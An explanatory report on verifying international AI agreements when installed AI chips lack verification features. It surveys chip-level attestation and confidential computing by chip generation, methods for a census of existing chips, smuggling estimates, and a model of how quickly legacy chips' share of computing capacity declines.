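# Verifying AI agreements when the chips already in use lack verification features

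## What the installed base is and what older chips can prove

An international agreement on AI would limit what states and companies may do with the most capable systems. It might require safety tests before a model goes into wide use, or cap the computation used to train one. Each party would want evidence that the others are complying. A verifier, which may be a state or an international body, would gather that evidence.

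Most verification proposals start from hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains that chips are physical objects that come from a few firms, whereas people can copy data and algorithms and send them around the world. High-end AI chips for data centers were less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced as of 2023, so rules aimed at them would not cover phones and laptops.

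The difficulty is the installed base, all the AI chips that firms have already made and put into service by a given date. Some of these chips can't give an outsider any evidence about themselves. Others have security features that their makers added for customers, not for treaty verification.

### From a chip to a cluster

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, mainly multiplying very large tables of numbers. The best known are Nvidia's data-center GPUs (graphics processing units) and Google's TPUs (tensor processing units).

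An accelerator sits in a server with ordinary processors (CPUs), which run the operating system and send it work over a connection called PCIe. For *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of Nvidia's chips, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) used a machine with a common layout of two CPUs and eight H100 GPUs. Racks hold many servers, and links faster than PCIe, such as Nvidia's NVLink, connect the accelerators directly to each other. In Nvidia's newest design, the Vera Rubin NVL72, the whole rack works as one computer, with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs listed by Nvidia. Racks joined by a fast network make a cluster. Google (2025) says that up to 9,216 of its Ironwood TPUs can be linked in one group, and O'Gara and colleagues estimated that the frontier companies each had more than 100,000 H100s when they wrote.

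### What a verifier needs to know

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, splits the verifier's task into four checks. Each party first declares its large clusters and what it uses them for. The verifier then checks that the party really ran the declared work, that this work complies with the rules, that the declared clusters did no other large job, and that the party has no undeclared large clusters. "Large" here means thousands of high-end chips working for several months.

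For a single chip, the facts to verify are where it is, who controls it and what it computes. O'Gara and colleagues add how many other chips it is connected to, because training a leading model takes fast communication among large numbers of accelerators. Location and ownership help with the search for hidden clusters. The workload matters for everything else, but it is by far the hardest of these facts to establish, because a data center training a forbidden model looks the same from outside as one answering customers' questions.

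### Firmware, attestation and trusted execution

Some chips can supply part of this evidence themselves. Four terms come up throughout the subject.

Firmware is low-level code that runs on the chip or its board, beneath the operating system, and usually needs the manufacturer's digital signature. On an H100, Nvidia's driver sends the chip a package of firmware, and a small controller on the chip checks Nvidia's signature before the code can run, a process called secure boot. This matters for verification because whoever approves the firmware can, in principle, control how the chip behaves from startup.

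Attestation is a cryptographically signed statement by a device about its identity and the software it runs. Gu and colleagues traced how it works on the H100:

1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a secret key, unique to that chip, into tiny fuses in the silicon.
2. At start-up the chip combines a fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, which it uses to sign reports.
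3. A checking program collects a chain of five certificates that leads from the chip to Nvidia's own root certificate, and asks an Nvidia server whether any of them has lost its validity.
4. The chip then sends a signed report with 64 records, which hold fingerprints of its firmware and settings.
5. The program compares these with reference values, which also come from an Nvidia server. One mismatch and the check fails.

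A trusted execution environment is a hardware boundary that hides code and data from whoever operates the machine. Confidential computing means running work inside one. For example, a hospital could process patient records on a rented H100 without the cloud company being able to read them. The records travel encrypted between the CPU and the GPU, and a firewall blocks the rest of the server from the GPU's protected memory.

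The broadest term is on-chip mechanism, which covers any feature built into a chip that reports or limits what the chip does. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives familiar examples, such as the iPhone's block on unauthorized applications. It also proposes operating licenses, under which a chip would stop working unless its owner regularly renewed a digital key from the manufacturer or a regulator.

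A valid H100 attestation report establishes that the chip is a genuine Nvidia product with known firmware, driver and settings. It does not show how many operations the chip performed last month, or for which model. To fill this gap, Baker and colleagues propose workload certificates, which are signed records that tie a trained model to the code and data behind it. A limited version exists as open-source software. A comprehensive version, which would stop an owner from quietly deleting a certificate or never making it, exists only as a design. Baker and colleagues also list recognizing models and data that the owner has disguised as an unsolved problem.

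Location checks are somewhat closer to being available. TRT World reported that Nvidia had privately demonstrated software that uses a chip's confidential-computing functions to estimate its location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers.

### Security features by chip generation

Chips therefore lack verification features to different degrees, depending on their maker and generation. A legacy chip is one in the installed base that lacks the features a given agreement requires. An H100 would be a legacy chip under an agreement that requires proof of workload, but might not be under one that only requires owners to prove which chips they hold.

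Nvidia's recent chip generations differ in their security features. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) reports that Hopper, the generation of the H100 and H200, was the first GPU family with a trusted execution environment, so earlier Ampere chips such as the A100 lack one. Nvidia's attestation system also began with Hopper, according to the program of the Confidential Compute Summit (2026). But on the server that Gu and colleagues tested, Hopper's confidential mode did not support several GPUs working together, which large-scale training requires. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that in the next generation, Blackwell, the mode also encrypts the NVLink traffic between GPUs. For Vera Rubin, Nvidia advertises a trusted execution environment that spans a whole rack.

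Google's account is different in kind, because Google designs its TPUs, runs them in its own data centers and checks them there. According to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), the company extended its security architecture to TPU hardware starting with the sixth generation, Trillium, and the result is "comparable to a typical TEE" (trusted execution environment). The identity keys belong to Titan, a security chip. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* describes a layout in which Titan shares a custom board with the main processor. Ironwood has a root of trust (the component from which all later security checks start) on the accelerator itself.

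At Amazon, customers can check the server. In September 2025, AWS (2025), Amazon's cloud division, announced attestation for its rented machines, including those with AI chips. AWS's own control software signs the attestation document, according to *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents*, and a separate security chip guards the server against unauthorized firmware. AMD advertises features closer to Nvidia's. For the MI350 series, it lists secure boot and attestation based on DICE, an industry standard for deriving a device's identity from a secret in the chip and the code it loads. An AMD leaflet on the MI350P presents confidential computing as a combination of that GPU with AMD's server CPUs. For the later MI400 series, AMD (2026) mentions secure boot and encrypted links between GPUs.

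The evidence is least settled for Huawei's Ascend chips, the main Chinese line. Baker and colleagues count Huawei among the designers that have implemented or announced some version of confidential computing, and Huawei has published a white paper on Ascend security. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, reports that American controls forced Huawei to stop producing the Ascend 910 with the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in 2020, and that two years later Huawei began selling a successor made in mainland China, the 910B. A verifier therefore could not assume that chips from the two supply chains have the same protections.

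In the table, "unconfirmed" means that the accounts in the last column do not settle the point. The chip may well have the feature.

| Chip generation | Signed firmware | Device identity key | Confidential computing | Attestation | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Ampere (A100) | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | No | No; began with Hopper | *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*; Confidential Compute Summit |
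| Nvidia Hopper (H100, H200) | Yes | Yes, in fuses on the chip | Yes, for single GPUs in 2025 tests | Yes, GPU by GPU | Gu and colleagues |
| Nvidia Blackwell | Yes, by a similar process | Implied by its attestation | Yes, including links between GPUs | Yes | *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*; Gu and colleagues |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Yes, across a rack | Yes, with extension to whole racks | NVIDIA; Confidential Compute Summit |
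| Google TPU before Trillium | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Not under the Titanium architecture | Unconfirmed | Google |
| Google TPU, Trillium onward | Yes, as part of a signed software chain | Yes, in the Titan security chip | "Comparable", in Google's words | Yes, checked inside Google | Google |
| Amazon Trainium | Server firmware guarded by a security chip | Unconfirmed | No operator access, by AWS's account | Of the server, signed by AWS | AWS; Wilson (2026), in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* |
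| AMD MI350 series | Yes | Yes | With AMD server CPUs | Yes | AMD; AMD |
| AMD MI400 series | Yes | Unconfirmed | Encrypted GPU links; the rest unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | AMD |
| Huawei Ascend | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Implemented or announced | Unconfirmed | Baker and colleagues |

The Hopper row rests largely on an outside team's measurements, while most entries in the other rows are the makers' own descriptions. A "yes" for the H100 is therefore stronger evidence than a "yes" for AMD or Vera Rubin.

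### Why commercial security falls short between rivals

Companies sell confidential computing to customers who rent machines from a cloud provider, trust the chip's maker, and want protection from the provider. Under an international agreement, the machine's owner is under suspicion, the maker may be a company from a rival state, and the verifier wants to see into the computation that the feature was built to hide.

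Trusted execution environments depend on the chip's maker because they take their root of trust from its hardware, as *EnclaveX* (2026), a design for confidential AI services, explains. On an H100, Nvidia issues the certificates, tells the checking program whether they are still valid and supplies the list of acceptable firmware. A Chinese inspector using this procedure would be relying on an American company at every step. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia over whether its location feature could serve as a back door, according to TRT World; Nvidia denies it. An American inspector of Ascend chips would face the same problem with Huawei.

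Google and Amazon pose a harder problem still, because each company designs the chips, owns them and signs the evidence. Google lets outside auditors examine its system and plans to open its attestation records to outside experts, but the check runs on an internal Google service. Wilson, the Amazon vice president who presented the Nitro System, listed among his key themes that confidential computing "fundamentally requires trust". That premise is sensible for a cloud business, but an arms-control inspector cannot accept it. Baker and colleagues think it may be possible to transfer the right to approve firmware from the maker to the verifier, which would help with the firmware but leave doubts about the silicon.

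A verifier that distrusts the chipmaker would want to examine the chip's design, but the designs are mostly closed. Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct Nvidia's system from patents, open-source driver code and intercepted messages. They tried to read the H100's control registers, the small storage cells that software uses to control the chip. Confidential mode hid nearly all of them, but 1,042 fields still returned values, and no public document explains what most of the registers do. They also found that the driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU but leaves most of the bookkeeping data sent with them readable, so a hostile host could reorder, repeat or drop commands. They couldn't analyze one major data path because its software is closed-source. The team reported its findings to Nvidia. Such flaws are ordinary in a complex product, but they are a problem for a treaty because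 nobody outside the company can tell how many more there are.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) concludes that rival states could trust a device only if it were fully open source, auditable and able to resist tampering by a state. No chip generation in the table has a published design of that kind. Publishing a design later would not fully solve the problem, because someone would still have to show that the installed chips match it. Baker and colleagues treat checking a chip against its design as an open research problem.

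Nvidia's security model accounts for an attacker with physical possession of the GPU, who may control the server, intercept traffic on the PCIe link, rewrite the firmware or pull the GPU out of its slot. It excludes attacks that open the chip's package to probe the circuits inside. Gu and colleagues call such attacks difficult and likely to destroy the chip. That risk is a strong deterrent for a thief with one GPU, but a government with thousands of them and its own semiconductor laboratories can lose a few. A device key extracted from one chip could then be used to sign false reports in that chip's name.

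An owner with something to hide may not need an attack, because confidential mode is a setting that takes effect when the GPU restarts, and the owner can leave it off. Baker and colleagues therefore ask for a secure boot that nobody can disable without leaving traces, and for random inspections to look for those traces.

Researchers disagree about how useful the existing features are. In 2024, CNAS argued that chips on the market already had much of the necessary functionality, and estimated that leading firms could harden it against determined attackers in 18 months to four years. It also argued that chips that only reveal tampering, without preventing it, could be enough where inspectors visit occasionally. Baker and colleagues think the current and next generations of chips are unlikely to be robust. They point to a graduate student who broke a certified Intel security module with a laptop,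 and to Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technologies. They concede that some products, including iPhones, have improved, and that today's features might turn out to be secure enough.

The two assessments disagree less than they seem to, because CNAS mostly describes chips that firms could build next, while hardware flaws in chips already sold usually remain. The more pessimistic view seems safer to plan on for the installed base. A Hopper report is useful evidence of a chip's identity when an inspector can also look at the machine, but it is close to worthless as the only evidence of what a rival state has been computing.

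### The gap that old chips leave

Even if every chip made after a certain date fully met the verifier's requirements, a party could still run forbidden work on chips it bought earlier. Baker and colleagues explain that this would weaken the whole agreement, because a cheater picks the check least likely to catch a violation, so the chance of detection is roughly that of the weakest check. They note that even chips that refuse to run forbidden work would give assurance only after someone had tracked down the chip factories and perhaps the older clusters.

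The number of chips involved makes this gap hard to ignore. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia alone shipped nearly 4 million data-center GPUs in 2023. A cluster of 100,000 would be about 2.5 percent of those shipments. Scrapping the old chips would also be difficult, since Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

That leaves five responses. The parties can update existing chips with new firmware or software of the kind Nvidia is building to let data-center operators monitor their own fleets. They can retrofit, attaching new hardware to a chip, server or cluster after manufacture, from a simple network tap to the sealed enclosure and small supervising processor that Petrie and colleagues propose. They can consolidate old chips into a few declared sites, where inspectors and cameras make up for what the chips lack.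 They can wait until newer chips supply so much of the world's computing capacity that the old ones hardly matter. Or they can accept that some capacity will escape every measure, and set the agreement's limits so that cheating with that much would gain a party little.

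## Counting the chips already in use

All five responses start from a list of chips. A verifier can't update, retrofit or move a chip it doesn't know about, and it can't decide how much unverified capacity to accept without some idea of how much exists. The census is the count and registration of existing chips when an agreement starts.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for AI agreements or for verifying them, and seven of the eight include a registry of chip locations. They also explain that if the parties track every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, hidden facilities can't grow, so the verifier has to search for hidden capacity only once, at the start. This first count matters so much because a chip it misses passes through no later checkpoint and can keep working outside the agreement for as long as the chip lasts.

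### Counting chips rather than buildings

A verifier could look for data centers and count the chips inside, or it could track the chips themselves. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend chips as the main target. One reason is distributed training, in which many data centers share a training run. If a treaty banned large runs, a cheater would probably train this way, and several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each might be enough. A verifier that watched only the largest buildings would miss them. Covert data centers may also be hard to find. Chips are also closer to the activity the treaty limits, and they come from a narrow supply chain.

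Koopmanschap and Barten describe how narrow the supply chain for advanced chips is. TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Three firms make that memory, and only ASML builds the most advanced lithography machines. Records from a few companies could therefore cover nearly every new accelerator.

The argument is weaker for chips already in use. No one tracked them for a verifier when they left the factory, so the verifier has to reconstruct their path from invoices and customs forms, and some paths will end at a reseller that has closed. The only way to find those chips may be to find the building they are in, and satellites help only with fairly large buildings. In practice, Scher and Thiergart would monitor both chips and buildings, but they expect chip tracking to be more reliable.

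They also list tracking existing chips among the measures whose development must start early. Most of the methods they review need years of research first, and many would be useful for domestic regulation even if no treaty follows. Counting chips by hand is an exception, since they think physical inspections could begin immediately wherever inspectors have access. Starting early would still make records easier to collect, because companies fail, sell servers and throw away paperwork. A government would find it easier to have owners register their chips now than to ask them for 2023's invoices in 2030. It could do this without any other state's consent, and the register would give the other parties to a later agreement records to check.

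### The census in five steps

Scher and Thiergart's basic method is self-reporting followed by inspection. Commercial and government records that already exist can strengthen it, and a full census would then run roughly like this:

1. Manufacturers hand over their sales records. For each chip the verifier wants the model, serial number, shipping date and buyer. Nvidia often sells to companies that assemble servers, so the verifier needs their records too.
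2. Owners declare what they hold, by serial number and site, including chips in storage. The duty falls on owners rather than users, because developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from cloud companies.
3. Governments open their export-control files. Licenses, customs entries and smuggling cases indicate which country a chip entered and sometimes which company received it. These files may become more complete: CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) includes a draft rule that would add a notification requirement for AI chips to the American export regulations.
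4. Inspectors visit the declared sites and compare serial numbers with the lists. Scher and Thiergart would also have them install security cameras, so that chips can't leave unseen after the count.
5. The verifier reconciles the totals. It compares the chips that manufacturers shipped with the chips that owners declared, and asks the parties to explain the difference.

In step four, inspectors can read a random sample of labels instead of every one. Suppose an owner declares 100,000 GPUs at one site, in 12,500 servers of eight, and has secretly moved out 125 servers, or 1 percent. If inspectors pick 300 servers at random, the chance that all 300 are in place is about 0.99 to the power of 300, or 5 percent. Checking 2.4 percent of the servers would therefore reveal the removal about 95 percent of the time. The sample needed to detect a 1 percent shortfall hardly grows with the size of the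 site.

Sampling can catch only false entries on the list, though. Undeclared chips aren't on the list, so they will come to light only through the reconciliation, a whistleblower or an intelligence agency. An owner could also move the same servers from site to site ahead of the inspectors. Simultaneous visits, seals, or signed attestation reports from GPUs that can produce them would make that harder.

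*Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling by the research organization Epoch AI, describes a case that resembles steps three to five on a small scale. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs since its founding in 2023, but when Nvidia cataloged the servers at the company's sites, it found the equivalent of some 86,000. Comparing two ordinary records, an import total and a site count, was enough to show that about 50,000 chips were unexplained. They were not necessarily smuggled, because chips can also be in a warehouse, in transit or at a site that nobody visited.

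### What public estimates add up to

The most detailed public estimates of the world's stock of AI chips also come from Epoch AI. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated a cumulative total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents. By April, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimated that Google owned around 5 million, roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies about 20 million at the end of 2025. The stock is now well above that. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, whose sales database was last updated on November 24, 2026, reports that Google's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 alone came to 2 million H100-equivalents. The ownership figures below are for the end of 2025.

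Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips account for over 60 percent of the total computing capacity, and Google's and Amazon's for much of the rest. Google's TPUs supply almost 4 million H100-equivalents. The database also covers AMD and the Chinese makers Huawei and Cambricon, but not the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, which Epoch AI believes are far fewer than Google's or Amazon's. The Nvidia data begin in 2022, so they omit the earliest A100s, which first shipped in 2020. Those chips add little capacity, but they would be legacy chips under almost any agreement.

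Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the five largest American data center operators, held 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024.

| Owner | Millions of H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Share | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | 14.3 | 71% | Nvidia's remarks on its largest customers, analysts' estimates, capital spending |
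| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4% | The company's own reports of GPUs and power capacity |
| xAI | 0.55 | 3% | Capacity of its two large data centers |
| Chinese companies, excluding smuggled chips | 1.12 | 6% | Sales of Nvidia's versions for China, analysts' estimates for Huawei |
| Everyone else | 3.36 | 17% | What remains of the total |

These numbers are estimates based on financial reports, not counts of chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the sales data explains that the Nvidia estimate starts from the company's reported quarterly revenue from computing products. The researchers divide this revenue among chip models, mainly using remarks in Nvidia's earnings reports, and then divide each share by an estimated average price. The result depends heavily on that price. The researchers estimate that Nvidia earned about $126 billion from the H100 and H200 outside China, which amounts to 5 million chips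 at $25,000 each or 4.2 million at $30,000. Published price reports range from about $20,000 to $40,000, partly because some refer to a chip and others to a share of a whole server.

To count TPUs, the researchers estimate how much Google pays Broadcom, which handles the physical design and orders the chips from TSMC. They then divide this by a price per chip calculated from production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. For Amazon they rely mostly on a figure the company disclosed, and for Huawei on outside analysts. An American verifier would most want to test the Huawei number, which is based on the least company data.

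Assigning chips to owners requires further estimation. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the ownership data relies on Nvidia's statements that about half of its data-center revenue comes from its largest customers, and on analysts' estimates of how that half is divided among them. CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs, discloses more. In 2024 it added 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts of capacity, or 1,472 watts per GPU including the surrounding equipment. With that ratio and similar ones for newer chips, Epoch AI could convert CoreWeave's later reports of power capacity into chip counts. A verifier could similarly estimate the number of chips at a declared site from its electricity meters.

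Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives 90 percent confidence intervals, most of which run from roughly two-thirds of the central estimate to 1.5 times it. Past corrections have been about as large. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, Epoch AI raised its estimate of total TPU capacity by 36 percent in January 2026 after changing its assumptions about which TPU versions Google was buying. In March, it cut its estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 chip from about 2.5 million units to 1.4 million after a disclosure from Amazon. A verifier that had trusted the earlier figure would have wrongly suspected Amazon of hiding about 1.1 million chips.

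### Chips or H100-equivalents

Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch AI's data to examine how much of the installed base an outsider could already find. They write that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them and identified facilities that house 15 percent of the total.

The unit is almost certainly H100-equivalents rather than chips. Five companies hold 71 percent of the 20.2 million, or 14.3 million. Adding xAI's 550,000 H100-equivalents and CoreWeave's 852,000 gives 15.7 million, which matches the paper's traced total. The difference matters because a newer chip counts as more than one H100-equivalent. Epoch AI treats about 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs at a data center in Abilene, Texas, as roughly 250,000 H100-equivalents. If a party declared a million Blackwell chips and the verifier compared this with an estimate of 2.5 million H100-equivalents,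 the party would seem to be hiding 1.5 million chips. A census therefore has to record physical chips, which inspectors can count, and then convert them to H100-equivalents by an agreed formula.

The researchers "traced" 15.7 million units by estimating, mostly from revenue shares, how much seven large companies bought. They did not follow the units to their owners. These estimates help a verifier judge what those companies should declare, but they provide very little information about where the chips are.

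The 15 percent figure for location comes from outside researchers who used satellite images, building permits and company documents, and looked only for large sites. Governments with inspection rights should do much better.

That leaves 4.5 million H100-equivalents outside the seven companies, of which the paper attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to others. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of this, leaving on the order of a million untraced. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

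Epoch AI thinks dozens of smaller cloud companies may own most of the capacity in the "others" category. National AI projects outside the United States also hold a good deal, and Tesla alone reported 120,000 H100-equivalents. These owners could simply declare their chips. The one-million limit is the weaker part of the argument, because it is a judgment rather than a calculation and holds only if the estimates for the seven big companies are right. A 10 percent error in their 15.7 million would be nearly 1.6 million H100-equivalents, which is more than the limit.

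### Reconciling a declaration with an estimate

Nvidia's figures allow a small test of step five. In late 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had sold 4 million Hopper and 6 million Blackwell GPUs outside China through October. He was counting the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell package separately, so the comparable Blackwell figure is 3 million. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. The two totals, 7 million and 6.84 million, differ by only about 2 percent, but the Blackwell figures differ by 460,000 chips. The researchers suggest that they may have assigned some revenue to the wrong generation or set the Blackwell price too high, and they chose not to resolve the difference fully. That is reasonable for market research, but a verifier would have to pursue the difference, because 460,000 chips could fill four very large clusters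 and because the two generations support different kinds of proof about a chip.

A verifier also can't check a declaration with an estimate that has been adjusted to match it. According to Epoch AI, when the researchers fixed a software bug in January 2026, their Hopper count rose above the number Nvidia had disclosed, so they raised their price assumptions, which brought the count back almost to where it had started. That makes sense for anyone who wants the best estimate from all the available evidence, but not for a verifier checking Nvidia's number.

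A better check would compare the memory, packaging and silicon wafers needed to make the estimated number of chips sold with the amounts suppliers produced. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* proposes this comparison, and a government could ask the suppliers directly for their production figures.

Suppose a party declares 2 million accelerators of one model. The verifier estimates 2.3 million from public data, with the usual error of up to a factor of 1.5 in either direction, so anything from about 1.5 to 3.5 million is plausible. The declaration falls well within this range, so the comparison establishes almost nothing. The party may be honest, or it may be hiding more than a million chips.

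Now suppose the manufacturer opens its shipping records, and these also show 2.3 million chips, but with an error of only 2 percent, or 46,000 chips. The party must explain a gap of 300,000. It points to 120,000 chips in warehouses, which inspectors confirm, and to 60,000 sold abroad, which the buyers' governments confirm. It says it scrapped 50,000, but it has documents for only 30,000. About 90,000 chips remain unexplained, or between 44,000 and 136,000 once the error is included. The explanation could be bad bookkeeping or one large hidden cluster.

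Even very accurate totals can miss a cluster of 100,000 chips, and the problem grows with the stock, since 100,000 H100-equivalents are only half a percent of 20 million. The verifier can get further by matching serial numbers than by comparing totals. If a serial number appears in the manufacturer's list but in no declaration, it identifies a specific undeclared chip, and inspectors can question its first buyer.

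### Resold, smuggled, scrapped and stored chips

Smuggling distorts the count most, because the last honest record of a smuggled chip lists the wrong owner. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The researchers based this on two estimates. For the export side, they added up the diverted or missing chips alleged in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. They then scaled up that total using a guess at the share of smuggling that comes to light, which could be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent. For the import side, they multiplied the number of sellers on China's gray market by the volume that each might handle. The central results were 530,000 and 700,000. Their agreement is mildly reassuring, but both depend on guesses.

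The smuggled chips are probably among the 3.36 million in the "everyone else" row, since most seem to have passed through server assemblers or smaller Asian cloud companies. Adding the central estimate of smuggled chips to China's holdings would raise them from 1.12 million to almost 1.8 million H100-equivalents, or about 9 percent of the world total. Epoch AI's estimate from customs records for the period since 2022 is similar, at about 10 percent, including chips that China makes itself.

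A census would count these chips poorly. The company that first bought them no longer has them to show inspectors, and whoever has them now would expose a supplier by declaring them. But selling such chips is not illegal inside China, so their holders may fear losing future supply more than prosecution. An amnesty for chips declared by a fixed date might persuade some holders to come forward, but American officials would have to accept rewarding people who broke US export rules.

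Ordinary resale is easier if both the seller and the buyer report the sale, but unclear ownership can cause miscounts. xAI shares ownership of its Colossus 2 data center with outside investors, and other companies have similar arrangements, so two owners might declare the same chips, or each might expect the other to declare them. The agreement could avoid this by requiring whoever operates the building to declare the chips in it.

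Scrapped chips have little effect on estimates of total capacity. Epoch AI doesn't subtract them, reasoning that the stock has grown so fast that old chips are a small part of it. They matter more in a census, because the easiest way to explain a missing chip is to say it was scrapped. Inspectors could ask to see dead boards before anyone destroys them, but for chips already scrapped there will often be only a recycler's receipt, or nothing.

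Chips in storage leave a different kind of gap in the count. At the end of 2025, Nvidia held $21 billion of inventory, about 30 percent of a quarter's sales, which Epoch AI's ownership figures leave out. CoreWeave probably had about 79,000 GPUs then that it had bought but not yet installed because it was waiting for power. Such delays are normal and usually last weeks or months. But stored chips use no electricity and give off no heat, so satellites and power meters can't detect them. Storage would therefore be a good place to hide a reserve, which only sales records would reveal.

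### How complete a census could be

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose that an international body keep a registry of chip factories, relevant chips and relevant data centers. Their report is the third part of the series in which Petrie and colleagues proposed sealed supervising processors for AI chips. Owners would have to register AI chips that lack these processors, and the body would check that nobody was stockpiling such chips in unregistered data centers. National intelligence agencies would search for violations and report them to the body, much as they do for nuclear technology.

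Aarne and Petrie expect the registry to work well but not perfectly. A basic version could grow fairly quickly, and very high assurance is likely if the parties have enough time. The task is manageable because the registry would cover only the most powerful chips relevant to AI. Some people could still get small amounts of unregistered computing power, but Aarne and Petrie think the system could still govern the most powerful models, because developing one in secret would take a large number of chips.

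That reasoning holds only if the leaks are small and scattered, and the smuggling record is mixed. Many of the deals that reporters uncovered in China were for a few hundred chips, sometimes 2,000. Yet by Epoch AI's count, a single alleged scheme involving employees of the server maker Supermicro accounts for about 80,000 of the roughly 157,000 chips in the publicly known diversion cases. A census is fairly well suited to finding a diversion of that size, because such a diversion leaves invoices, shipping records and a buyer with far more servers on paper than in its buildings. The census will probably miss the many small sales, and distributed training could make the chips from those sales more useful to a cheater who manages to bring them together.

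## How fast new chips replace old ones

Waiting is the response that takes the least work from chip owners. Once manufacturers build verification features into new chips, legacy chips, including those a census missed, supply a shrinking share of the world's computing capacity. Dilution lowers their share as owners add newer chips, and attrition removes them as they fail or are retired.

An older chip generation's share of computing power can fall even while its total computing power grows. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia's Ampere generation, which includes the A100, supplied 87 percent of the computing power of Nvidia's data-center chips at the end of 2022 and 21 percent two years later. Over the same period, the total computing power of the Ampere chips in service rose by about a tenth, because new deliveries outweighed the estimated failures. Ampere's share fell only because Hopper chips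 such as the H100 arrived in much larger quantities.

### A model of the legacy share

Suppose the world has total capacity T on the day the first chips with the required features go on sale. All of it is legacy capacity. If total capacity grows by a factor g each year, it reaches T × g^t after t years. Meanwhile some old chips stop working. Call the fraction that survives s(t), which starts at 1 and falls over time. The surviving legacy capacity is T × s(t), and dividing it by the total gives

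legacy share = s(t) / g^t

The starting capacity T cancels out, so the share falls equally fast whether the world has a million chips or a hundred million.

The rest of the capacity is newer, but some manufacturers may not adopt the features. If a fraction f of the new capacity carries them, then

covered share = f × (1 − s(t) / g^t)

Setting s(t) to 1 assumes that no old chip ever fails. This is cautious because any failures would make the legacy share fall faster.

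| Growth of total capacity per year | Legacy share after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 5 years | Years until it falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 times | 30% | 9% | 3% | 0.3% | 1.9 |
| 2.5 times | 40% | 16% | 6% | 1% | 2.5 |
| 2 times | 50% | 25% | 13% | 3% | 3.3 |
| 1.5 times | 67% | 44% | 30% | 13% | 5.7 |

The last column comes from solving the first formula for t. If no chips fail, the legacy share falls to x after ln(1/x) / ln(g) years.

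However long the verifier waits, the covered share of capacity cannot rise above f, the share of new capacity whose makers adopt the features. Suppose f is 90 percent and capacity grows 2.5-fold each year. After three years, the covered share is 0.9 × 0.94, or about 84 percent. Of the remaining 16 percent, about 6 points are old chips and 9 are new chips without the features. As the old chips' share shrinks further, the covered share approaches 90 percent.

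### Which growth rate to use

The first two rows of the table use growth rates that Epoch AI published in 2026. Epoch AI estimated the higher rate, 3.3 times a year (90 percent confidence interval 2.7 to 4.1), by fitting a trend line to the computing power of the chips sold in each quarter since 2022. It reported the lower rate, about 2.5 times a year since 2024, in October 2026.

The two figures differ mainly because the first trend line includes the surge of 2023 and the second starts after it. According to Epoch AI, quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold that year, as companies rushed to buy H100s after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The lower rate is therefore the better guide to the next few years.

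Both rates describe sales, but the model needs the growth rate of the whole stock. Sales and stock grow at the same rate only if sales have grown steadily for a long time. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to sales of about 5.3 million H100-equivalents in 2024 and a stock of about 6.9 million at the end of that year, rising to about 20 million by the end of 2025. Sales in 2025 were therefore about 2.5 times those of 2024, but the stock grew by a factor of 2.9 because it was small when sales surged.

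If sales grow 2.5 times again in 2026, to about 33 million, the stock will reach about 53 million, 2.6 times its size a year earlier. This fits Epoch AI's November 2026 report that compute capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year. A verifier that extrapolated from the stock's growth in 2024 or 2025 would expect old chips' share of the stock to shrink faster than it will.

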